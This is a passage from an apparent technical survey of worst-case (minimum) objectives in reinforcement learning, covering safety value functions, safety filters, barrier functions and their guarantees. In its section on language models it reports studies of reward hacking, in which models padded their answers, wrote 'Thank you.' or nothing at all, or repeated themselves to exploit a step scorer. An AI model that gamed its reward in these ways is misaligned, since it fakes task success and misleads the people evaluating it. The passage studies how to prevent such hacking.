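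The grid method also needs the equations of motion in advance. Shih, Meier and Rai point out in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that engineers often compute safe sets before the robot runs, because the computation takes a long time, and assume they know exactly how the robot will move. Any error in that assumption makes the safe set wrong. Their framework learns a safe policy in simulation, starts with a cautious safe set, and updates it as the robot gathers information about how it actually moves.

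### Training a network instead

A neural network can replace the grid because its size need not grow exponentially with the number of variables. The network usually learns $Q(s,a)$, the highest minimum margin the agent can secure if it starts in state $s$ with action $a$. Training is ordinary deep Q-learning with a different target.

1. **Collect transitions.** The agent acts, partly at random, and the program stores each state, action, margin and next state.
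2. **Compute a target for each stored transition.** With the discounted safety equation from the previous section, the target is

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma \min\Big(r,\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big).$$

3. **Fit the network.** The program adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$. It often computes the targets from an older copy of the network, so that they don't move with every adjustment.
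4. **Raise $\gamma$ towards 1.** The network from each stage provides the starting guess for the next one.
5. **Read off the policy.** In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$.

In the earlier example, the car is 30 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second. If the driver brakes fully for half a second, the car is 21 metres away at 16 metres per second, and its value is still 5. If the driver coasts for half a second instead, the car is 20 metres away, still at 20 metres per second, and its value is −5, so a crash is now unavoidable.

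The target for coasting should therefore be close to −5. The target depends on $\gamma$ even if the network already has the right value for the next state.

| $\gamma$ | Target for coasting | Target for braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | −1.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | −4.65 | 5.25 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 |

At $\gamma = 0.8$, coasting looks safe, so a program that starts with a low $\gamma$ to converge quickly has to raise it later, which slows convergence.

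The program also has to distinguish between two reasons for an episode to end. If the episode ends because the car has crashed, the target is the final margin, which is negative. If it ends because time has run out, the program should still use the value of the next state. Otherwise, a car that is one second from an unavoidable crash would count as safe.

Step 5 involves a choice that doesn't arise with sums, because two actions can have the same $Q$ even when one leads to a better state. If a robot is 2 metres from an obstacle, moving away and keeping its distance both have $Q = 2$, since the minimum can't exceed the present margin. The agent then has no reason to move away. *CrossSafe* (2026) and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) both define the best policy by the value of the next state alone, which favours moving away but requires a model that predicts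 where each action leads.

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the program can't try them all. Both papers describe the standard solution, an actor-critic algorithm. One network, the safety critic, learns $Q$, and a second, the actor, learns to choose actions to which the critic gives high values.

### When an adversary chooses the disturbances

With an adversary, the next state also depends on a disturbance $d$, and the target uses the worst one:

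$$y = (1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma \min\Big(r,\ \min_{d}\max_{a'} Q(s'_d,a')\Big)$$

Here $s'_d$ is the state that follows disturbance $d$. The order of moves matters. Suppose a driver steers left or right on a narrow bridge while a gust comes from one side, and the outcomes have the following values.

| | Gust from the left | Gust from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 1 | −1 |
| Steer right | −1 | 1 |

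The value is 1 if the driver feels the gust before steering, and −1 if the gust can respond to the steering. Akametalu and colleagues let the disturbance respond to the controller's current action, but not to its future ones. Rao and colleagues use the same convention, which makes the safe set smaller than it would be if the controller could respond to the disturbance.

A simulator can try every possible disturbance if there are only a few. If there are infinitely many, the programmer can train another network as the adversary, rewarding it for lowering the value that the controller tries to raise. When the adversary misses the worst disturbance, the values are too high and the controller looks safer than it is, because the minimum over some disturbances is never lower than the minimum over all of them.

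The designer also has to decide how strong the disturbances can be. The survey describes a 2014 method that uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to estimate their range from the motion observed so far. It also cites a 2018 method, applied to drones in winds of limited strength, that refines its safety analysis with data from the flight.

Adding an adversary has so far limited the size of the problems. The survey lists 14 works and the highest number of dimensions for which each published results. All six that considered an adversary needed a model of the motion, and none went beyond 10 dimensions. Five others worked without a model and ignored disturbances, and these reached as many as 112 dimensions, most of them laser scanner readings.

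Another option is to treat disturbances as random and learn the probability of failure instead of the margin, although the result is then no longer a worst case. The survey describes a 2023 method of this kind, which reached 76 dimensions. The method records only whether each state is a violation, so it avoids the averaging error that graded margins cause.

### The experiments of 2019

Fisac and colleagues first compared safety results from Q-learning with numerical solutions and with analytic solutions, which are exact formulas like the one for the car. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, including a lunar lander and a half-cheetah (a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane). According to the survey, they trained these policies with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to good results, and used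 the safety value function as the critic.

The comparison with known solutions is stronger evidence that the equation and the learning algorithm work as intended than the tests with 18 variables, because it can reveal a wrong value in any state, including states that a good policy would never visit. The 18-variable tests show that training can run on a much larger problem, but computing a grid solution to compare against is infeasible at that size.

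Researchers can still run the learned policy and see whether it fails. Without randomness, a run that stays safe proves that its starting state was safe for at least that long. If the network's value for that state over the same period was negative, it was too low. A failed run is harder to interpret, because failure may have been unavoidable from that state or the policy may have made a mistake that a better one would avoid.

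According to the survey, Fisac and colleagues tested the method without disturbances, so their results support it only for systems that move exactly as the simulator predicts.

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a more recent paper, also compares learned values with a numerical solution on a classical benchmark, but it replaces the minimum with a cost that accumulates over time. The total cost is negative exactly where the system can reach the target set. The accuracy of the learned values is therefore evidence for this alternative objective, not for learning a minimum.

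### Emergency steering on slippery roads

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is about a car that has to steer around a sudden obstacle without skidding. Positive numbers represent danger in the paper, but reversing the signs makes the method easier to compare with the others.

The safety margin has two parts. The first treats the car and the obstacle as rectangles and measures the gap between them along the directions of their sides. If there is a gap in any of these directions, the rectangles don't overlap. The second measures stability and is positive if the car would recover from a small sideways slide or rotation.

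Jiang and colleagues rescale the two parts and combine them with a smooth approximation of their minimum. This approximation is always slightly lower than the true minimum, so it errs towards caution. For example, a car exactly at the limit of both parts counts as unsafe.

The program learns the value function from recordings of a real vehicle in extreme manoeuvres, and tries no actions of its own at this stage. Taking the maximum over actions is therefore a problem, because the network may overvalue a manoeuvre that no driver in the data performed. Jiang and colleagues therefore train a second network on the recorded actions only, and give more weight to the safer ones. If the weight $\tau$ is 0.5, this network learns the average value of the recorded actions, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, its estimate approaches the value of the best recorded action.

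The learned value still depends on how often drivers chose the best manoeuvre. Suppose the data contain two manoeuvres in some state, with values of 1 and −1. With $\tau = 0.9$, the network learns 0.8 if both are equally common, but 0 if only one driver in ten chose the better one. These errors underestimate safety, but they make the safe set depend partly on the drivers' habits.

Disturbances cause an error in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues define the value function by the worst disturbance, but their training target uses the recorded next state, so fitting the network to many targets averages over the disturbances. If the present margin is 1, and the next state has a value of 1 half the time and −0.5 otherwise, the undiscounted average is 0.25. The worst case is −0.5, so the state is unsafe by their definition even though the average is positive. Their algorithm also takes $\gamma$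 as a fixed input, so the optimism from discounting remains.

Jiang and colleagues train the final driving policy in a simulator to maximise an ordinary discounted sum of rewards rather than the minimum, while keeping the expected discounted sum of costs below a limit. They derive the cost from the value function, so that it is 0 for states in the learned safe set and rises to 1 outside it. A limit of 0.1 would allow one run in ten to incur a full cost of 1 at the first step. The survey criticises such constraints because they tolerate some violations and do not guarantee lasting safety.

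Jiang and colleagues report that, in simulation and on a real vehicle, their method reached the goal more often than the baseline methods, steered more smoothly and kept larger safety margins. The policy was trained on a straight, slippery road with a rectangular obstacle, and it controlled only the steering while another controller held the speed. The tests also involved avoiding obstacles on slippery roads, so they support the method for that kind of emergency but provide little evidence about dry roads, bends or several moving cars. The safety margin is also the quantity that the method was designed to protect. Because the rewards already included a penalty for collisions, the improvement can't be credited to the minimum alone.

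### Monitoring a robot arm

A minimum can also help judge a policy that somebody else has trained. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses it to monitor robot arms that learned a task by imitating human demonstrations. Such policies can fail when an object is slightly to one side of its position in the demonstrations.

The margin at each step is a weighted average of three scores, minus a threshold. The scores measure whether the camera can see the object, whether the object looks like those in the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is in a good position to grasp it. A small network chooses the weights, because the gripper unavoidably blocks the view at the end of a grasp. Because the scores are averaged, a good score can make up for a bad one within a step, but a good step can't make up for a bad step later on.

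The value function then follows the form of discounting that preserves the sign:

$$Q(s,a) = \min\big(h(s,a),\ \gamma\, Q(s',\pi(s'))\big)$$

Here $h$ is the margin and $\pi$ is the existing policy. The equation does not maximise over the next action, so a negative value means that this policy is heading for failure, even if a better one could still succeed. When the value approaches zero, the monitor changes the proposed action in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest. Ahmed and Begum acknowledge that this is a heuristic, because they have no model of how the robot's actions change its surroundings.

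To learn where the policy fails, the program needs examples of failure, which are dangerous and slow to collect on a real robot. Ahmed and Begum build a visual copy of the scene from 100 photographs, which takes about 20 minutes. They run the policy about 500 times per task in this copy, moving the object by up to 5 centimetres, rotating it by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. They also deliberately push some runs towards the boundary of the safe set. About 40% of the runs fail.

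Most actions near this boundary are still unfamiliar to the network. Ahmed and Begum therefore add a training term that pushes the value down as an action moves away from one that succeeded. This gives the monitor a direction in which to correct the action, but $Q$ is then no longer purely an estimate of the lowest future margin.

Ahmed and Begum tested the system on two tasks with a real Franka arm, and report that policies which had failed under disturbances succeeded consistently with the monitor. These results measure success at the task, not the accuracy of the learned values. They claim the assurance only when objects move by at most 5 centimetres and turn by at most 30 degrees, the same range as in training, and when the lighting leaves the object visible. The visual copy also does not simulate contact or friction, so the monitor probably learned little from the training failures about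 objects that slip after a good grasp.

The number of runs limits what any such hardware test can establish. Even 30 successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 10%. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

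## Has a minimum objective been used to train language models?

Language models have been trained with a minimum objective, though mostly on maths problems. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PURE, a method that trains a language model to maximise the lowest score given to any step of its written solution. Later in 2025, two other groups trained safety value functions for language models, one to prevent offensive output and the other to prevent agents from acting unsafely.

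PURE treats writing a solution as a decision process. The state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and an action is the next step, which the program adds to the text. The environment is therefore deterministic, although the model chooses its steps partly at random. The model also needs no separate record of the running minimum reward, because the state contains every earlier step.

### Process reward models and reward hacking

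The rewards come from a process reward model, a second neural network that reads a solution and scores each step. The usual alternative is a verifiable reward, where a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is harder to exploit, but it requires a known answer and doesn't identify which step of a long solution went wrong. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, add that such a reward can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

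A process reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained on its scores can learn to exploit them, raising its score without doing the task better. This is called reward hacking. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) checks for reward hacking by tracking the average score and the true accuracy during training, which should rise together. The models in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) wrote nonsense or unnecessary steps because these received high scores.

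Researchers had more success using process reward models to choose between finished solutions. They typically rated each solution by its lowest step score and kept the highest-rated one. In training, however, they added the step scores. Cheng and colleagues blame this mismatch for much of the reward hacking and use the minimum in training too.

### How PURE assigns credit

Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the scores of the steps, and let $w$ be the worst step. PURE gives step $t$ the credit

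$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score in the solution. Later steps get 0 because they didn't affect the minimum. The minimum recursion would instead give them the lowest score still to come.

Standard training code adds up rewards, so Cheng and colleagues reweight the scores and leave the rest of the code alone:

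$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight, and the weights of all the steps add up to 1. Lower scores get larger weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the worst step's weight approaches 1, and the sum of the new scores approaches the lowest original score. Cheng and colleagues used $T = 0.1$.

Here is a failed solution in four steps, with made-up scores and no discounting.

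| Step | Score | Credit under a sum | Credit under the exact minimum | Reweighted score | Credit under PURE, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.00 | −0.48 |
| Outlines a plan | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.00 | −0.48 |
| Makes a calculation error | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.44 | −0.48 |
| States a wrong answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Before updating the model, the program subtracts a baseline computed from the model's other solutions to the same problem. Ignoring this baseline, summing the rewards encourages the model to restate and plan, and discourages it from calculating. The model can raise its total by 0.9 with each extra planning step without ever attempting the problem. Under the minimum, extra planning steps add nothing, and high scores on other steps cannot offset the −0.5.

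The program takes the minimum over each finished solution before averaging over solutions, so it avoids the averaging error of the simple recursions. But it gives zero credit to steps after the worst one, which can favour a worse step over a better one when all the scores are positive. Suppose a first step scores 0.8 and the model can continue with a step that scores 0.9 or one that scores 0.3. The 0.9 leaves the minimum at 0.8 and gets a credit of 0, while the 0.3 lowers the minimum and gets a credit of 0.3. At $T = 0.1$ the credits are 0.24 and 0.30, so training still slightly favours the worse step. A clear error with a negative score does correctly get the lower credit. The method of Nägele and colleagues, which rewards each step with the change in the running minimum, would give 0 and −0.5 here and rank the steps correctly in both cases.

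### What the experiments found

Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked the steps of maths solutions as right or wrong. When they used the scorer to choose among 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH dataset, 62.6% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer.

They then trained three small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 8,000 problems from the same dataset, with eight solutions per problem in each batch. One version used only process scores, another used only verifiable rewards, and a third used process scores for all the problems and known answers for about 800 of them. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, in per cent.

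| Base model | Before training | Process scores, minimum | Verifiable rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With the minimum, process scores alone did about as well as verifiable rewards. (The five scores listed for the reported average of 49.3 average 48.3, which would make that row a tie.) The runs with process scores also reached the same accuracy on one benchmark, MATH-500, in about 30% as many training steps. That figure doesn't count the work of training the scorer and labelling its data by hand.

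The combined version's lead is less solid than its score of 53.3 suggests. Most of the lead comes from AMC23, a 40-problem test on which the combined version solved 33 problems and the other two solved 24 each. On the other four benchmarks, all three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B average between 45.3 and 46.0. The combined version was still ahead on all three base models.

Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, even in the version that also had verifiable rewards. By step 80, average accuracy had dropped to about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model, and the published training records, *Logs of PURE*, show that it kept falling. The model had learned to write thinking steps without solving anything, as in the four-step example.

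This is strong evidence against a plain sum of process scores, but it doesn't show that only a minimum can fix the problem. *On Designing Effective RL Reward* had already reduced reward hacking in 2024 with two changes to the rewards, one of which bounds their total.

### How models hacked the minimum

Every run that used process scores alone ended in reward hacking, even with the minimum objective. In the run Cheng and colleagues describe, the hacking began at step 270. The process score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The accuracies in the table come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect what happened to the model afterwards.

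The models had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer's input, which includes only the text up to the step being scored. The scorer therefore gives a polite opening a high score even when no solution follows.

The minimum probably makes this trick more attractive. If "Thank you." scores 0.9 and the steps of a correct solution score 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the solution gets the higher reward under the sum (3.2 against 0.9) but the lower reward under the minimum (0.7 against 0.9). An extra step can never raise the minimum, so a model that has written one high-scoring sentence cannot increase its reward by continuing. The sum had the opposite fault of rewarding padding.

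The baseline caused another short-answer problem. In one version, the program subtracted an average score at every step, so solutions with more steps lost more. The model learned to put the whole solution into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline per token (a word or part of a word) and dividing by the maximum length allowed.

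Known answers to a tenth of the problems were enough to stop the "Thank you." replies and keep training stable, because an empty reply never matches the right answer. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process scores for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365 despite the known answers. A few long, repetitive solutions had reached the right answer, and within five updates the model was repeating itself everywhere. Counting such solutions as wrong hardly helped, because the model learned kinds of repetition that the check didn't detect.

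Using the minimum limits what a model can gain from a wrongly high score on one step, as long as another step gets a low score. It does not help when every step is scored too high, and a one-sentence reply has only one step, so a single wrong score is enough.

### Other ways to stop the hacking

Later researchers have mostly tried to improve the scorer. Gadetsky and colleagues trained one without correctness labels, using a language model's own judgement of where solutions first go wrong. In reinforcement learning, models still hacked it, but less often and less severely than a scorer trained on correct labels. *CAPO* (2025) argues that any learned scorer of this kind is inherently open to hacking, and has a language model read the whole solution and point out the wrong steps. Cheng and colleagues had suggested a similar scorer as a possible fix for the empty replies.

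Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, go back to a sum but change what it adds up. Their scorer estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ goes wrong if all the earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is $\log(1 - h_t)$, and these rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability that the whole solution is right:

$$\sum_{t} \log(1-h_t) = \log \prod_{t} (1-h_t)$$

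No reward is positive, so a model can't raise its total by padding, just as it can't under the minimum. Unlike the minimum, the sum counts several doubtful steps as worse than one. Zhang and colleagues report that training on these rewards was more robust to hacking than training with existing kinds of scorer, and performed about as well as training on verifiable rewards.

Padding remains a problem for other scorers. In *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), models trained only on process scores from two existing kinds of scorer wrote longer and longer responses. The responses scored high, but the models' accuracy fell.

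### Steering away from offensive text

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, use a minimum objective while a model generates text, without retraining the model. The state is the model's internal representation of its latest token. The safety margin is 0.5 minus a separate classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive. They train a small network to predict the lowest margin still to come, using the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues. They leave out the equation's maximum over actions because the network is meant to predict what happens if nobody intervenes.

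When the value falls below a threshold, the program tries small random changes to the internal representation and keeps the one that gives the highest value. Karnik and Bansal tested this on five open models, using prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive text. The share of responses that became inoffensive ranged from 54% for Falcon-7B to 85% for Qwen2-1.5B.

They also trained a version that predicts only the margin at the end of the response, which directly tests what the minimum adds. On Falcon-7B this version succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 54% when using the minimum, but on the other four models it was at most 6.4 percentage points worse. Using the minimum gave earlier warnings on all five models. It also gave more false alarms, at least on Llama2-7b, where it flagged 25% of harmless responses, compared with 16% for the simpler version. If 14% of responses are offensive,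 as they were for this model on one of the test sets, about six in ten alarms would be false when using the minimum.

Karnik and Bansal used the same classifier to compute the training margins and evaluate the results, so the experiment mainly shows that steering improves scores on that classifier. They acknowledge that the classifier covers only one kind of harm and that steering made some models less coherent. For example, one steered response asked how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

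### Guarding an agent

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines the margin by what happens in the world instead of by the text. Its system, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. ReGuard is trained in a simulator, where it learns the discounted safety value of each possible output. If another model proposes an output with a negative value, ReGuard replaces it with its own choice.

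In the main test, a language model steered a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. The margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. When ReGuard chose every action, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller that had access to the exact state of the simulator. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, did so in 39.5% of runs.

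Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a monitor that predicts only whether the next action causes a crash. This monitor often raised the alarm too late for even a good backup driver to recover. The value function can warn earlier because it accounts for crashes that are several steps away but already unavoidable.

The other tests were easier or smaller. In an online shop, ReGuard had to keep a shopping cart under 50 dollars by removing items before checkout. It succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and its base model succeeded from five. OpenAI's GPT-4o also succeeded from seven, without any training for the task. In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by a language model. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, but ReGuard's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so it only had to phrase the advice persuasively.

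ReGuard overestimated its own driving ability, flagging as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which it then failed to recover. Discounting makes the values more optimistic, and ordinary errors in the network could do the same. Training also depends on a simulator that reliably detects failures, and Pandya and colleagues note that many tasks for language-model agents don't have one.

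## What does a correct value function guarantee?

In an environment without randomness, an agent with the exact value function can keep every reward at or above the value of its starting state. An inexact function also gives this kind of guarantee if it satisfies an inequality.

### The inequality and its proof

Let $r(s)$ be the reward in state $s$, let $s'$ be the state that action $a$ leads to, and let $c$ be the lowest reward the designer will accept. Suppose a function $V$ satisfies

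$$V(s) \le \min\Big(r(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big) \qquad\text{wherever } V(s) \ge c.$$

If $V$ is correct, an agent that starts in a state with $V(s) \ge c$ and always moves to the next state with the highest $V$ never receives a reward below $c$.

To prove this, call the starting state $s_0$. The inequality implies that $r(s_0) \ge V(s_0) \ge c$, so the first reward is high enough. It also implies that some action leads to a state whose value is at least $V(s_0)$. The agent moves to the state with the highest value, so $V(s_1) \ge V(s_0) \ge c$, and the same argument applies again from $s_1$. Repeating it gives

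$$c \le V(s_0) \le V(s_1) \le V(s_2) \le \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(s_t) \ge V(s_t) \ \text{ at every step } t.$$

Every reward is therefore at least $V(s_0)$, which may be well above $c$. The proof requires each state to have a best action, which is always true if there are finitely many actions.

The true value function $V^*$ satisfies the inequality with equality. It is the largest function that satisfies the inequality in every state, by the same argument that showed $V^*$ is the largest solution of the minimum equation. If the inequality holds only in states where $V(s) \ge c$, then $V$ may exceed $V^*$ in other states, but the guarantee doesn't cover those.

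Solutions of the discounted safety equation violate the inequality whenever the present margin is higher than the best next value, so they don't have this guarantee.

### A cautious function for the car

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls a function a safety certificate if its properties prove that a system can stay safe. In the earlier example of a car driving towards a wall, the distance to the wall is not a certificate. When the car is 30 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, even full braking brings it to 21 metres within half a second, so the required inequality, 30 ≤ 21, fails.

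The exact value, $x - v^2/16$ with full braking at 8 metres per second squared, is a certificate. The more cautious function $x - v^2/12$ is also a certificate, and gives the closest a driver would come to the wall when braking at only 6. At 40 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, the exact value is 15 and the cautious one is about 6.7. An agent that relies on the cautious function still can't hit the wall from there, but using it rules out some safe states.

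The value function of any fixed policy gives the same kind of guarantee, because the best next state is at least as good as the one the policy would choose. A designer can therefore get a guarantee by simulating a good enough policy, without finding the best one.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use a related idea with a learned backup policy. A program simulates this policy from the current state and checks that the robot stays within the limits and reaches a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe for ever. If the backup policy is bad, fewer states pass the check, but those that pass are still safe. Yun and colleagues report 100% safety on tasks with up to 10 state variables, including a simulated quadrotor. Their proof requires an exact, deterministic model of the robot's motion.

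### Adding disturbances

The proof also works when a disturbance $d$ from a known set affects the next state. The inequality becomes

$$V(s) \le \min\Big(r(s),\ \max_a \min_{d} V(s'_{a,d})\Big) \qquad\text{wherever } V(s) \ge c,$$

where $s'_{a,d}$ is the state that follows action $a$ and disturbance $d$. The agent now takes the action whose worst possible next value is highest. Whichever disturbance occurs, the next value is at least $V(s)$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

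The disturbance may be random or adversarial. It may even respond to the agent's action, which *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) deliberately allows. The guarantee does not require knowing how likely each disturbance is, but the set must contain every disturbance that can occur.

### The safe set

When the reward is a safety margin and $c = 0$, the exact value function's guarantee holds at every state in the safe set, where $V^*(s) \ge 0$.

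The exact value function gives the largest region in which a robot can stay safe. Finding some safe region is easy. For instance, a robot standing still in a static room can avoid collisions by never moving, but Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that customers may not want such a robot. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) proves the corresponding result about the largest region for a robot that follows a fixed motion policy. No correct certificate can accept a state outside the safe set, so a filter based on the exact value function interferes least.

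### The safety filter

A safety filter lets a designer train a task policy for something other than the minimum, such as speed, and still keep the agent in the safe set. If the task policy proposes the action $a_{\text{task}}$, the filter's rule is

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } \min_d V^*(s'_{a_{\text{task}},d}) \ge 0 \\ \arg\max_a \min_d V^*(s'_{a,d}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

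An agent that starts in the safe set stays there, because the filter accepts only actions that keep it there, and the action in the second line always does.

Suppose a driver approaches the wall and wants to coast the whole way. The filter checks every half second and brakes at 8 when it intervenes.

| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Value now | Value after coasting | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 5 | Allows coasting |
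| 30 | 20 | 5 | −5 | Brakes |
| 21 | 16 | 5 | −3 | Brakes |
| 14 | 12 | 5 | −1 | Brakes |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 1 | Allows coasting |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | −3 | Brakes |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 | Brakes |

The car stops 1 metre from the wall. An agent that moved to the state with the highest value from the second row onwards would have stopped 5 metres away. The filter only keeps the value from falling below zero, so the driver can use up any margin above that.

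Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter of this kind doesn't lower the best task performance that a safe policy can achieve, because it overrides only actions that would leave the safe set. Designers can therefore train the task policy behind the filter without considering safety.

### Control barrier functions

The filter's sudden switches can make a robot jerk back and forth between the two policies. A control barrier function gives a smoother alternative. In discrete time, this is a function $h$ that is negative wherever the margin is negative, and for which the agent can always choose an action with

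$$h(s') \ge \beta(h(s)) \qquad\text{wherever } h(s) \ge 0,$$

where $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0) = 0$. With $\beta(h) = h/2$, for example, the value may fall by up to half at each step but can't become negative. The value inequality is stricter, since it requires an action that doesn't lower the value at all. Oh and colleagues prove that the exact value function is a valid control barrier function for any $\beta$ with $\beta(h) \le h$, even with disturbances. Wang and colleagues note that there is no universal recipe for constructing other barrier functions, and that their safe sets are often smaller.

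A filter based on this condition picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. In the first row of the table, coasting would cut the value from 15 to 5, which is less than half of 15. With $\beta(h) = h/2$, the filter would therefore brake gently, at about 1.9, instead of waiting and then braking at 8.

Oh and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, while a trained adversary pushed it with up to 50 newtons of force. Across 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% without a filter, 38% with the switching filter and 100% with the smoother one. Both filters used learned values, so neither had the exact guarantee. Oh and colleagues say the switching filter's late interventions amplified the errors in these values. The smoother filter also used an adversary trained against a wider range of controllers, which may explain part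 of the difference.

### The weaker guarantee for an expected minimum

An expected minimum limits only how often the reward can fall below $c$. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $M$ be the lowest reward on a trajectory. If the expected minimum is $1-\delta$, the average shortfall from a perfect score is $\mathbb{E}[1-M] = \delta$. The shortfall is never negative, and it exceeds $1-c$ on every trajectory where $M$ falls below $c$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average shortfall is at least $p(1-c)$, so

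$$p \ \le\ \frac{\delta}{1-c}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ and $c = 0.5$, the limit is 2%.

| Expected minimum | Limit for $c = 0.1$ | Limit for $c = 0.5$ | Limit for $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 1.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 0.11% | 0.2% | 1% |

The expected minimum alone doesn't allow a better limit. If 98% of trajectories have a minimum of 1 and the others have a minimum just below 0.5, the expected minimum is almost exactly 0.99. In a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day, 200 could then fall below 0.5. The limit also depends on rewards having a known maximum. If the reward is a distance in metres with no maximum, half of all trips could crash even with an expected minimum of 10, as long as the minimum distances on the other trips average 20 metres.

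Maximising the expected minimum can even make very low rewards more likely, as when it led to choosing the ferry over the steady road in the first section.

The value inequality has a counterpart when outcomes are random. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, describe a function $v$ that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If $v$ rises on average by at most a fixed number, now called $\beta$, in one step from any safe state, then the chance of failure within $T$ steps of starting in state $s$ is at most $v(s) + T\beta$. For example, $v(s) = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0001$ limit the chance of failure within 100 steps to 2%. If the reward is 0 for a failure and 1 otherwise, subtracting this limit from 1 gives a lower bound on the expected minimum reward. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*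 (2024) derives similar conditions by relaxing a Bellman equation that, like the undiscounted minimum equation, can have more than one solution.

Hsu and colleagues consider a probabilistic guarantee appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare failures may be acceptable. For self-driving cars, they warn that a statistical assessment can overlook extreme events because such events are rare.

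### What the guarantee leaves open

Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee establishes only the conditions under which a system will avoid a particular kind of failure. They are replying to the objection, sometimes raised by critics, that such guarantees promise absolute safety. Even an exact value function leaves the following problems unsolved.

**The reward may not measure every harm.** In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, the robot failed if a monitored corner of its body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. A robot that kicked a bystander without stumbling would keep its full margin. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that should tell a user to choose a microwave-safe bowl. A margin that measures only offensive language would not reflect the danger of using the wrong bowl.

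**States that the agent can't observe.** A car's camera records the same image whether or not a child is hidden behind a parked van. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes this problem for safety filters that work on a compressed representation of what a robot sees. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same representation, the filter must treat them alike, so a guarantee about the representation doesn't automatically apply to the real system. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found that policies can become unsafe when the representation leaves out information that the safety margin depends on. One solution is to define the value function on the set of states that the agent can't rule out, though the car would then have to slow down at every parked van.

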